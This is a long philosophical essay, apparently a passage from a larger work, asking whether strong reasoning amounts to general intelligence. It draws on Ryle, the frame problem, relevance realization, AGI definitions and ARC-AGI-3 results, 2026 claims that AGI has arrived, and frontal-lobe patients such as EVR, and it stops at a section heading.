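In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently only when they first consult a rule and then follow it. On this view, a chess player moves well because she first goes over the relevant maxims. But she can also go over maxims well or badly, since she might dwell on endgame advice during an opening. If every intelligent act requires an earlier intelligent consultation, she must first consult rules about which maxims to consult, then rules about which of those rules to consult, and so on, so she could never make a move. Ryle concluded that knowing *how* to do something is different from knowing *that* something is the case. He pointed out that people could reason before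 Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning.

Some philosophers reject that conclusion. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. They also argued that people can use what they know without first calling it to mind, as they do when they turn a doorknob. But the regress argument requires only this second claim. Reasoning models meet that requirement. They may write pages of considerations before they answer, but they produce each word of those pages without first consulting written reasoning about which word to choose.

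### The frame problem

Researchers in AI ran into the same difficulty when they tried to build a reasoner out of logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

A robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. One rule states how painting changes an object's colour, and another states how moving changes its position. It follows from these rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving does not change colour and that painting does not change position. Such statements are called "frame axioms",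 and a programmer needs almost M × N of them for M actions and N properties. A household robot with 200 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 200,000.

A much shorter rule would be that nothing changes unless there is a reason to think it does. Ordinary deduction can't express this rule, because new premises never cancel its conclusions. The assumption that moving an object doesn't change its colour, however, has to be dropped if the robot moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers spent years developing logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, and according to the encyclopedia, this narrow version of the problem is more or less solved.

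The wider version is about which consequences are worth considering. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates it with three robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, so it does. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it didn't infer that the bomb would come out too.

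So the designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, can label consequences as relevant or irrelevant, but it sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and then that bomb goes off as well.

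R2D1 fails because it has to examine each consequence to find out that it wasn't worth examining. More rules make this worse. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who pointed out that a deductive system with added statements about relevance still derives every useless conclusion, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". More knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the exact probability of everything that could follow from its action. It knows there is a 0.999996 probability that the room will contain no live elephants and a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time runs out.

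People avoid this trouble so easily that they rarely notice it. McCarthy illustrates it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When shown the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. None of his remarks is a logical error. He lacks the ability to see what the puzzle is about, and no finite list of exclusions could make up for that.

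### Fodor on relevance

Telling a robot to consider only what is relevant is not enough, because relevance depends on the task. After taking a cup from a cupboard, a robot making tea needs to consider that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to consider the patch of shelf where the cup stood. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw another regress, because the robot needs to know its situation to tell what is relevant, and needs to pick out relevant features to recognise its situation.

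Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that nothing can set limits in advance to what might turn out to be relevant. For a traveller deciding when to leave for the station, the timetable matters, but so may a football match, because of the crowds, and even the price of copper, if thieves have been stealing cable from the railway. The price of copper becomes relevant only through the traveller's other beliefs, so a designer can't mark out one part of a robot's memory as the part about catching trains. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and he considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining this side of the mind as computation.

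Fodor accepted that people take shortcuts, but he argued that a shortcut limits what to consider, and nobody had explained how the mind knows where to set the limit. Allowing a robot to use rough shortcuts and often get things wrong, as people do, would leave this unexplained. Search engines don't explain it either. They can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of searching for that combination.

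Dennett did not share Fodor's pessimism. He thought AI should be "credited with a discovery, not accused of a crime", because anyone explaining how brains work faces the same problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, likewise defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in context. Brains are such systems, so the problem has a solution, and the dispute is over whether computers can use the same one.

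Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a computational solution to the frame problem, discussed in Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010). In their model, many specialised processes run at once, each responding to its own kind of information, and the one that wins a competition between them broadcasts its message to the rest. The system therefore doesn't have to go through every belief in turn, but it is less clear what makes the right process win.

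### Selection without rules

All these difficulties arise for systems that keep their knowledge as a list of sentences and work on it with explicit rules. Language models are not built that way. Suppose a model's input describes Dennett's room and asks what will leave it along with the battery. Before the model produces its next fragment of text, it gives every earlier fragment a score, *s*, by multiplying and adding numbers that represent the fragments. It then turns the scores into weights. Fragment *i* gets the weight

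e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

If "bomb" scores 4, "battery" scores 2 and eight other fragments score 0, the exponentials of the scores sum to about 54.6 + 7.4 + 8 = 70. "Bomb" gets 78 per cent of the weight, "battery" gets 11 per cent, and the other eight fragments, including the colour of the walls, share the remaining 11 per cent. The network combines information from the fragments in these proportions, using a mechanism called attention, and repeats the process in many successive layers. The scores in a real model are seldom as easy to interpret as these. Without anyone specifying that bombs matter, training adjusts the numbers behind the scores to give useful fragments more weight, because this improves the model's predictions of text.

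A model that works this way looks at every fragment of its input, much as R2D1 looked at every consequence. But checking each fragment takes a few multiplications instead of a proof, and the hardware carries out huge numbers of them at once. The model also doesn't store what it learned in training as a list that it has to search. Fodor could still object that nobody has explained why the scores come out right when they do, and some philosophers mentioned in the encyclopedia argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. That is a fair complaint about how well we understand these systems, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail.

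*Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes a more practical objection, the "prediction frame problem", in which language models remain tied to their original data and design and can't learn as they go. A model's weights do usually stay fixed after training, but a harness can add new facts to the input, and the attention scores apply to those facts too.

Anyone who answers the regress arguments by pointing to trained networks has accepted premise 2, because the answer works only if thinking needs something besides rules of inference, which the networks then supply. The answer does imply that machines can have this additional thing, but that is consistent with premise 2.

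This answer also creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because strong reasoning seems to depend on a sense of relevance. Lean can check a proof using only rules, but a system that has to find one must choose among correct steps, very few of which lead to a proof. With just ten options at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many for OpenAI's 10,000 agents to try. A system that went through them in order would fail as R1D1 did. The models that proved hard theorems in 2026 must have had some way of favouring promising steps, so a system can't be very good at inference and have no sense of relevance. Its sense of relevance could still be limited to problems that somebody has stated.

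### Whether relevance can be computed

Some researchers hold that no machine can have the real thing. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use the term relevance realization for the process by which a living thing picks out what matters and so turns an ill-defined situation into a definite problem. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter. Relevant features have no property in common that would define them.
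2. An algorithm works in a "small world", in which someone has already fixed what counts as an input, a step and a goal.
3. An algorithm for finding what is relevant would need a set of candidates to search. Choosing that set is another problem of relevance, which would need another algorithm with its own set of candidates, and so on.
4. Organisms do realize relevance, so they don't do it by running an algorithm.

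They think machine learning is no exception, because developers still supply the frame, if only indirectly. They add that things can matter only to something with goals of its own. A bacterium has a stake in what happens around it because it must keep rebuilding itself or die, but a program has no such stake.

The third step depends on what "algorithm" means. If it means a procedure that represents relevance and reasons about it, the regress is real. But a neural network's algorithm consists of instructions for arithmetic, none of which refers to relevance. The laws of physics don't refer to it either, yet a brain that obeys them can still pick out what matters. In both cases, the regress can stop at a process that selects things without using a rule for selecting them.

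Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm might "superficially mimic" the process, and claim only that it can never capture the whole process. They compare this limit with Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unproved, which Roger Penrose also used to argue that minds are not computers. But falling short of perfection doesn't separate machines from people, who don't judge relevance perfectly either. Dennett gives the example of people who plan how to move a piano and get stuck at an obstacle they could have foreseen. And if the argument allows the mimicry to be arbitrarily good, it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task.

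Another difficulty for premise 2 is that bacteria count as having relevance realization. If every living cell has it, its presence alone can't explain why human intelligence is general. People must have much more of it, or something else as well, and the argument about small and large worlds doesn't show that machines can't have that. The separate claim about stakes concerns whether a system has final goals, so it bears on premise 3.

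The theory's supporters have not always thought it ruled out computers. John Vervaeke, a co-author of the 2024 paper, helped introduce relevance realization in 2012 in a form that the later paper describes as computationalist. A blog review, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, tries to reconcile the newer view with the idea that cognition arises from an organism's interactions with its surroundings and is still a kind of computation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that computation alone cannot fully replicate human intelligence, partly because it takes consciousness to depend on a system's physical make-up, but it grants that computers can do a growing range of tasks very well. More evidence about performance may therefore never settle this disagreement.

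### How well models pick out what matters

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 models in the role of a city guide. The prompt listed ten facts about the city, such as mimosa in bloom, children playing in a square, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wanted to walk to the library, and the model had to decide which facts affected the route. Then the path by the café closed, and the visitor decided to go on to a museum by train, which made the delays relevant. Several commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high over five attempts, while the small open models' scores varied. The study was small, and the test was easy by Dennett's standards because the list was short and the prompt asked outright which items to ignore.

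Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) present a harder case in *Realize What Matters*. They asked AI systems how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings whose writers mostly don't understand what they are seeing. The crew of Dracula's ship disappear one by one, and his name never appears in the log. To count them as his victims, a reader has to connect a "tall, thin man" on board with a description in someone else's diary. All nine existing systems in the comparison missed the deaths on the ship. One of them had dropped the deaths from its memory before it reached the passages that would have explained them.

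Theologitis and colleagues then built a harness on principles from the theory of relevance realization. The model reads every document twice, the second time alongside its summaries of all the others, so that it can notice when one document makes a detail in another important. For example, a newspaper report of an unnamed corpse tied to the ship's helm seems of little use until the model reads in the captain's log that he planned to tie his hands to the wheel. The model then designs a table or other structure to suit the question, fills it in, and works out the answer from it. This system found all 13 victims. On two larger tests with collections of real documents, it beat the best of the nine other systems by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

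The systems mostly ran on a fairly small open model, so their failures don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would miss. The improvement is more informative, because the harness is an algorithm, and it got better at finding what was relevant because its designers drew on a theory whose co-author now says that algorithms can't fully do this. The designers did contribute the idea of reading everything twice, but that idea isn't specific to Dracula.

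The systems in both studies were told what to look for, whereas nobody had asked R1 about the bomb. There is less evidence on whether AI systems can notice what is relevant without being told, and it is mixed. The Claude subagent in the Riemann work found a route that its brief had not suggested, but OpenAI's paper on multiplying matrices did not identify its second result as possibly the more important one.

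## What general intelligence is said to include

Nearly every definition of general intelligence includes more than inference, usually memory, perception, speed, or the ability to learn quickly. This supports premise 2. Premise 3 concerns a more specific capacity, setting and judging one's own aims, which very few definitions mention.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and music. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests, and call it the positive manifold. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head.

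Spearman's explanation was that a single quantity, which he called *g* or the general factor, affects every test to some degree. Suppose vocabulary scores have a correlation of 0.8 with *g*, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, and scores on the shape test have a correlation of 0.7. If *g* is the only thing the two tests have in common, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists can only observe the correlations between tests, so they use a method called factor analysis to estimate from these how strongly each test depends on *g*.

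A single factor, *g*, doesn't fully explain how test scores correlate. Memory tests, for instance, correlate with one another more strongly than *g* alone predicts. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model therefore has three levels. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes them as *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this model.

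The positive manifold is a good reason to expect a person who reasons well to have other abilities too. An employer who hires someone for her skill at logic can be fairly sure that she will also remember what she learns from one day to the next. But *g* is a fact about how people differ, and nobody knows exactly what causes it. Shared genes and schooling may contribute, and one ability may help another develop. None of these causes has to operate in a machine. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but a model can still be excellent at one thing and very bad at another to a degree that is very rare in people.

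The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model doesn't include an ability to choose goals. In an IQ test, the examiner sets the task and decides what counts as a good answer. A child who decides that the test isn't worth her time and stops working gets a low score, whether or not she is right. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that the tests measure, so the absence of goal-setting from the model is weak evidence that goal-setting isn't part of intelligence.

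### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this model into a test for AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score, and tests AI systems on tasks like those psychologists give to people.

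| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
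| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

If GPT-5 reasoned perfectly, its reasoning score would rise from 7 to 10 and its total from 57 to 60 per cent. This slightly understates the importance of inference, because mathematics and parts of reading and vision also depend on it. But on this definition, even a system that reasoned better than any human and had full marks in reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge would be only 40 per cent of the way to general intelligence if it scored zero in the other six abilities.

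Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reasoning's one-tenth share reflects that choice, and someone who gave it half the marks would not be making a factual error. Premise 2 is true under either weighting, but how much more than inference general intelligence includes depends on the weights.

Fourati objects to adding the scores up at all, because this allows strength in one ability to make up for having none of another. He suggests replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

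M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weak scores matter more, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero and would stay zero even if its reasoning score were perfect.

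However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 scored just 1 of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 48 per cent. Fourati reports 16 per cent for GPT-5 rather than 0 because his formula replaces a zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved that result. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, and gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. He points out that 24 is closer than 57 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid test, but many other formulas would also give a number near 24.

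After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but his IQ was above average, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords. A geometric mean of his abilities would be close to zero. That seems absurd as a description of what he could do in an afternoon, but less so for what he could manage in a year, since he needed other people to look after him. He had wishes of his own, so his dependence was not due to a lack of aims. If an AI system needs people to steer it through a long project, poor memory may likewise be the whole explanation.

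The 57 per cent score is now old, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better in an agentic harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 per cent.

The ten abilities do not include choosing goals. The closest is planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as devising a sequence of actions "to achieve a specific goal". A system could score 100 per cent even if it acted only when asked.

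Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive taxonomy also has ten parts, one of which is reasoning. The others are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is unsure. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between tasks, and they come closer to self-direction than anything on the other list. But people need them to stick to any goal, including one their boss gave them. A 2023 DeepMind scheme defined levels of AGI by how many tasks a system can do and how well, and graded autonomy separately.

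### Legg and Hutter's formula

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided lists of human abilities altogether. They defined intelligence, in the words Todd quotes, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms are as follows.

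- π is the agent, which is treated as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
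- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore have a small K and a large weight.

If the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 13 bits long, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the simpler one counts eight times as much. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores about 0.00090 on the pair. An agent with those rewards swapped scores about 0.00031. The full score is the sum of infinitely many such terms, and nobody can compute it exactly because no program can compute K for every environment.

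The formula has no term for reasoning, which counts only as far as it brings in reward, as does anything else that works, including good habits. It has no term for choosing goals either, because the reward comes from the environment. If an environment rewards an agent only for pressing a red button a thousand times, an agent that considers this pointless and never presses the button has a V of 0, however good its reasons. In terms of the five human contributions, the formula applies only once someone or something else has chosen the goal.

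*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a similar verbal definition but denies that any single number can capture general intelligence without arbitrary choices. On this view, a system with outstanding general intelligence may still fail at something obvious. The error with the small kiwis would then be evidence of one weakness, but would not show that the models lacked general intelligence.

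### Learning an unfamiliar game

Legg and Hutter's definition is about what an agent achieves. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two card players start with the same knowledge and become equally good, but one has played ten games and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet argued that skill alone can mislead because developers can produce it with enough training data.

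Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test built on this idea. The test is a collection of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

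The score for a level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the system's number, squared. If a typical successful person takes 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25 per cent. If the system takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15, so a system that completes only the first three can't score more than 6/15, or 40 per cent.

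The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that people as a group can solve every game, although an individual might get stuck on many of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it.

The foundation counts "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, because the player has to work out what to aim for. But the AI system is told in its instructions that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The designers have already decided what counts as winning, and the system has to discover it. This resembles the second of the five contributions, formulating the problem, but does not involve judging whether the game is worth playing.

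When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was 0.5 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning between turns and condensed long histories to make them fit, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level after the first.

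ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both kinds of harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. It scored 99.9 per cent in the "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, well above its score at maximum effort in the first. For these games, keeping track of what it had already worked out seems to have helped Astra more than extra thinking on each turn. This fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that memory was a serious weakness of earlier models, but it also suggests that ordinary software can supply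 much of what is missing.

A harness can also contain a good deal of human intelligence, which is why the foundation distrusts harnesses designed for its games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent in a harness that researchers had built with some of the public games in mind. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without that harness. This objection applies less to the adapter that Astra used, because it manages memory in general and contains no strategy for the games.

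In the second harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. People are still much cheaper. Participants received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that. Its stated reason, which anyone who holds premise 3 could also give, is that the games have fixed rules and goals, whereas the real world is open-ended.

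### Gopnik's four kinds of intelligence

A player in one of these games has to spend some actions finding out how the game works and others trying to win. Alison Gopnik, the psychologist who denies that general intelligence exists, thinks these two activities call for different kinds of intelligence, which often interfere with each other. Exploration is finding out how the world works, and children are very good at it. Exploitation is using what one knows to get what one wants, which adults do better. Gopnik also includes care, which means looking after others and helping them reach their own goals, and cultural transmission, which means learning from other people and passing knowledge on. She sees language models mainly as a means of cultural transmission, like writing or libraries.

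Care is the part of this scheme most relevant to premise 3. A parent has to judge what is good for a child who demands ice cream for breakfast, and neither the child's request nor the parent's convenience settles the matter. None of the other definitions so far includes that kind of judgement. But if Gopnik is right, care is a separate ability with its own uses, so calling it a missing part of *general* intelligence is misleading. Premise 2 would then have to be weakened to the claim that people have important abilities besides inference, which hardly anyone disputes.

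### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They note that we credit a colleague with general intelligence on the basis of her conversation and work, without looking inside her head or expecting her to know every subject and never make mistakes. They want to apply the same standard to machines, and they require "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*).

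An account by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes three tiers of evidence they considered. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people ever achieve it. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The Navier–Stokes proof came seven months later, and it strengthens their case if it counts as a revolutionary discovery.

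They accept that language models don't form their own goals or start work unprompted, but they write that "intelligence does not require autonomy" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering every question correctly, but only when asked. Such an oracle would surely be intelligent. If so, general intelligence doesn't include setting one's own aims, and premise 3 is false. A system could then be fully general and still be a tool that people direct. This is awkward for the original view, which attributes the need for direction to a lack of general intelligence.

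In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner replied that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly. He complained that Chen and his co-authors had asserted the opposite with almost no argument. His criticism is fair, but the oracle example is harder to dismiss than he allows. Someone could ask the oracle which goals to adopt in a new situation, and by hypothesis it would answer correctly. It lacks only the initiative to raise the question. People could agree about everything the oracle will do and still disagree about whether initiative is part of intelligence.

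In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue instead that the original idea of AGI included "autonomous goal-directed behavior". They say language models lack lasting goals and rely on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose definition does concern agents that act, so an oracle that never acts does not obviously fit it. But Legg and Hutter's formula requires an agent only to pursue a goal, not to choose one. Marcus also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", which gives no marks for autonomy or choosing goals. The three also claim that models struggle with long tasks. That claim is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, although people formulated that task and steered the work.

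Other critics doubt that behaviour can establish intelligence at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, points out that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to consider how a machine produces its answers as well as how good they are. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of language models explains what they do, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent.

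Maudlin's table shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. It is less relevant to systems that prove theorems nobody had proved before, since no one could have put those proofs in a table. Vannacci's argument seems to prove too much, because if a known mechanism rules out intelligence, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts fragments of text also doesn't explain how it finds a proof. Neither objection depends on who chooses the goals, so even if one of them succeeded, it wouldn't support premise 3.

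A more substantial disagreement is about the efficiency of learning. Chen and his co-authors say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This is obviously true of chess skill, but Chollet would reply that the quicker learner is more intelligent and will be further ahead when both take up a new game. Models learn language from vastly more words than any child hears, but Astra's results suggest that a model can pick up a new game quickly after that training.

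The definition also has a problem. Daniel Story notes that Chen and his co-authors start by comparing AI with humans, describing a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because OpenAI's charter, for one, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so what Chen and his co-authors say about the Oracle of Delphi can't show that AGI in that sense has arrived.

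Todd accepts human ability as a standard but denies that models had met it in early 2026. He wrote that they were still worse than almost everyone at work lasting more than a couple of days, at dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and at learning from long experience, and that they couldn't beat children at Pokémon. By July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed. Todd's other examples may or may not have stayed true for longer, but anyone who relies on a list like this has to keep it up to date.

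In September 2026, after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Astra's scores at the time ranged from nearly perfect on FrontierMath Tier 4 to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, a stronger, unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is not evidence that Astra has general intelligence.

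## People who reason well but direct themselves badly

No definition of general intelligence can settle whether a strong reasoner will also be able to direct itself. People provide some evidence, since they are the one case of general intelligence that almost nobody disputes. Reasoning and self-direction usually go together in people, so we hardly notice that they are different abilities. But some people with brain injuries do well on intelligence tests and can no longer manage their lives, and many healthy people are better at solving problems than at deciding what to do.

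### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report that he was prudent and responsible at home and at work until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

EVR's test results gave little sign that anything was wrong. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that his IQ was over 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people. He also scored well on verbal fluency, which measures how many words a person can think of in a short time. But he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt after starting a risky business with a man of doubtful reputation, and divorced twice in two years. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he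 could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

He still knew how people ought to behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio described awkward social situations to him in 1991, he could suggest ways of handling them and predict the consequences about as well as anyone else. But he seems to have been unable to use this knowledge when making his own decisions.

One patient proves that this combination is possible, but not that it is common. Newstead and colleagues looked for research on patients who do well on tests but struggle in everyday life, and found only 28 relevant documents among more than 20,000 search results. Many of the recent ones were opinion pieces that relied on a handful of old case studies. Doctors are also more likely to write up a striking case than an ordinary one. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a severe one-sided frontal injury who showed none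 of the classic personality changes.

*The Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Meningioma Lesions* provides some evidence from a larger group, 70 people who had surgery for meningiomas, which are tumours in the lining of the brain. They coped less well with everyday life afterwards, and the decline was greater in those with ventromedial damage than in those without it. The two groups did not differ in intellect, memory or language. EVR was therefore probably an extreme example of a real effect of ventromedial damage on everyday life.

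### Shopping with a list of rules

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess thought ordinary tests missed such problems because the examiner does much of the organising, by saying what to do, when to start and when to stop. Few tasks in these tests last more than several minutes. In 1991 they published two tests that removed most of the examiner's help.

In the six-element test, people had 15 minutes to divide between six simple tasks. They could switch whenever they liked, but had to follow some rules about the order and the time. In the multiple-errands test, they went to a street of shops with a list of things to do and another set of rules. *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning* describes a later version for hospitals, which includes collecting an envelope from a secretary, buying a postcard and a bottle of water, and using the internal telephone. Each errand is easy on its own,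 but it is hard to choose an order, keep the rules in mind and notice when it is time to move on.

Shallice and Burgess tested three patients with frontal injuries. All three did very badly, although they had generally done well on conventional tests (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2021, *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*). The experimenters had chosen the goals and formulated the tasks, so the patients failed only at steering the work, which is one of the five contributions that make up human direction.

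Tom Manly and colleagues later gave the six-element test a more realistic setting. In their Hotel task, people have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, none of which they have time to finish. Patients tend to become absorbed in one job and neglect the others. They did better when they heard an occasional sound meant to remind them of the overall goal. The sound didn't indicate which job to do next, so the patients evidently still knew the plan and only needed help returning to it. Jarred Sumner's "keep going" messages to Claude had similarly little content. A person or system can depend heavily on outside direction that takes almost no intelligence to provide.

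### Patients who wait for a prompt

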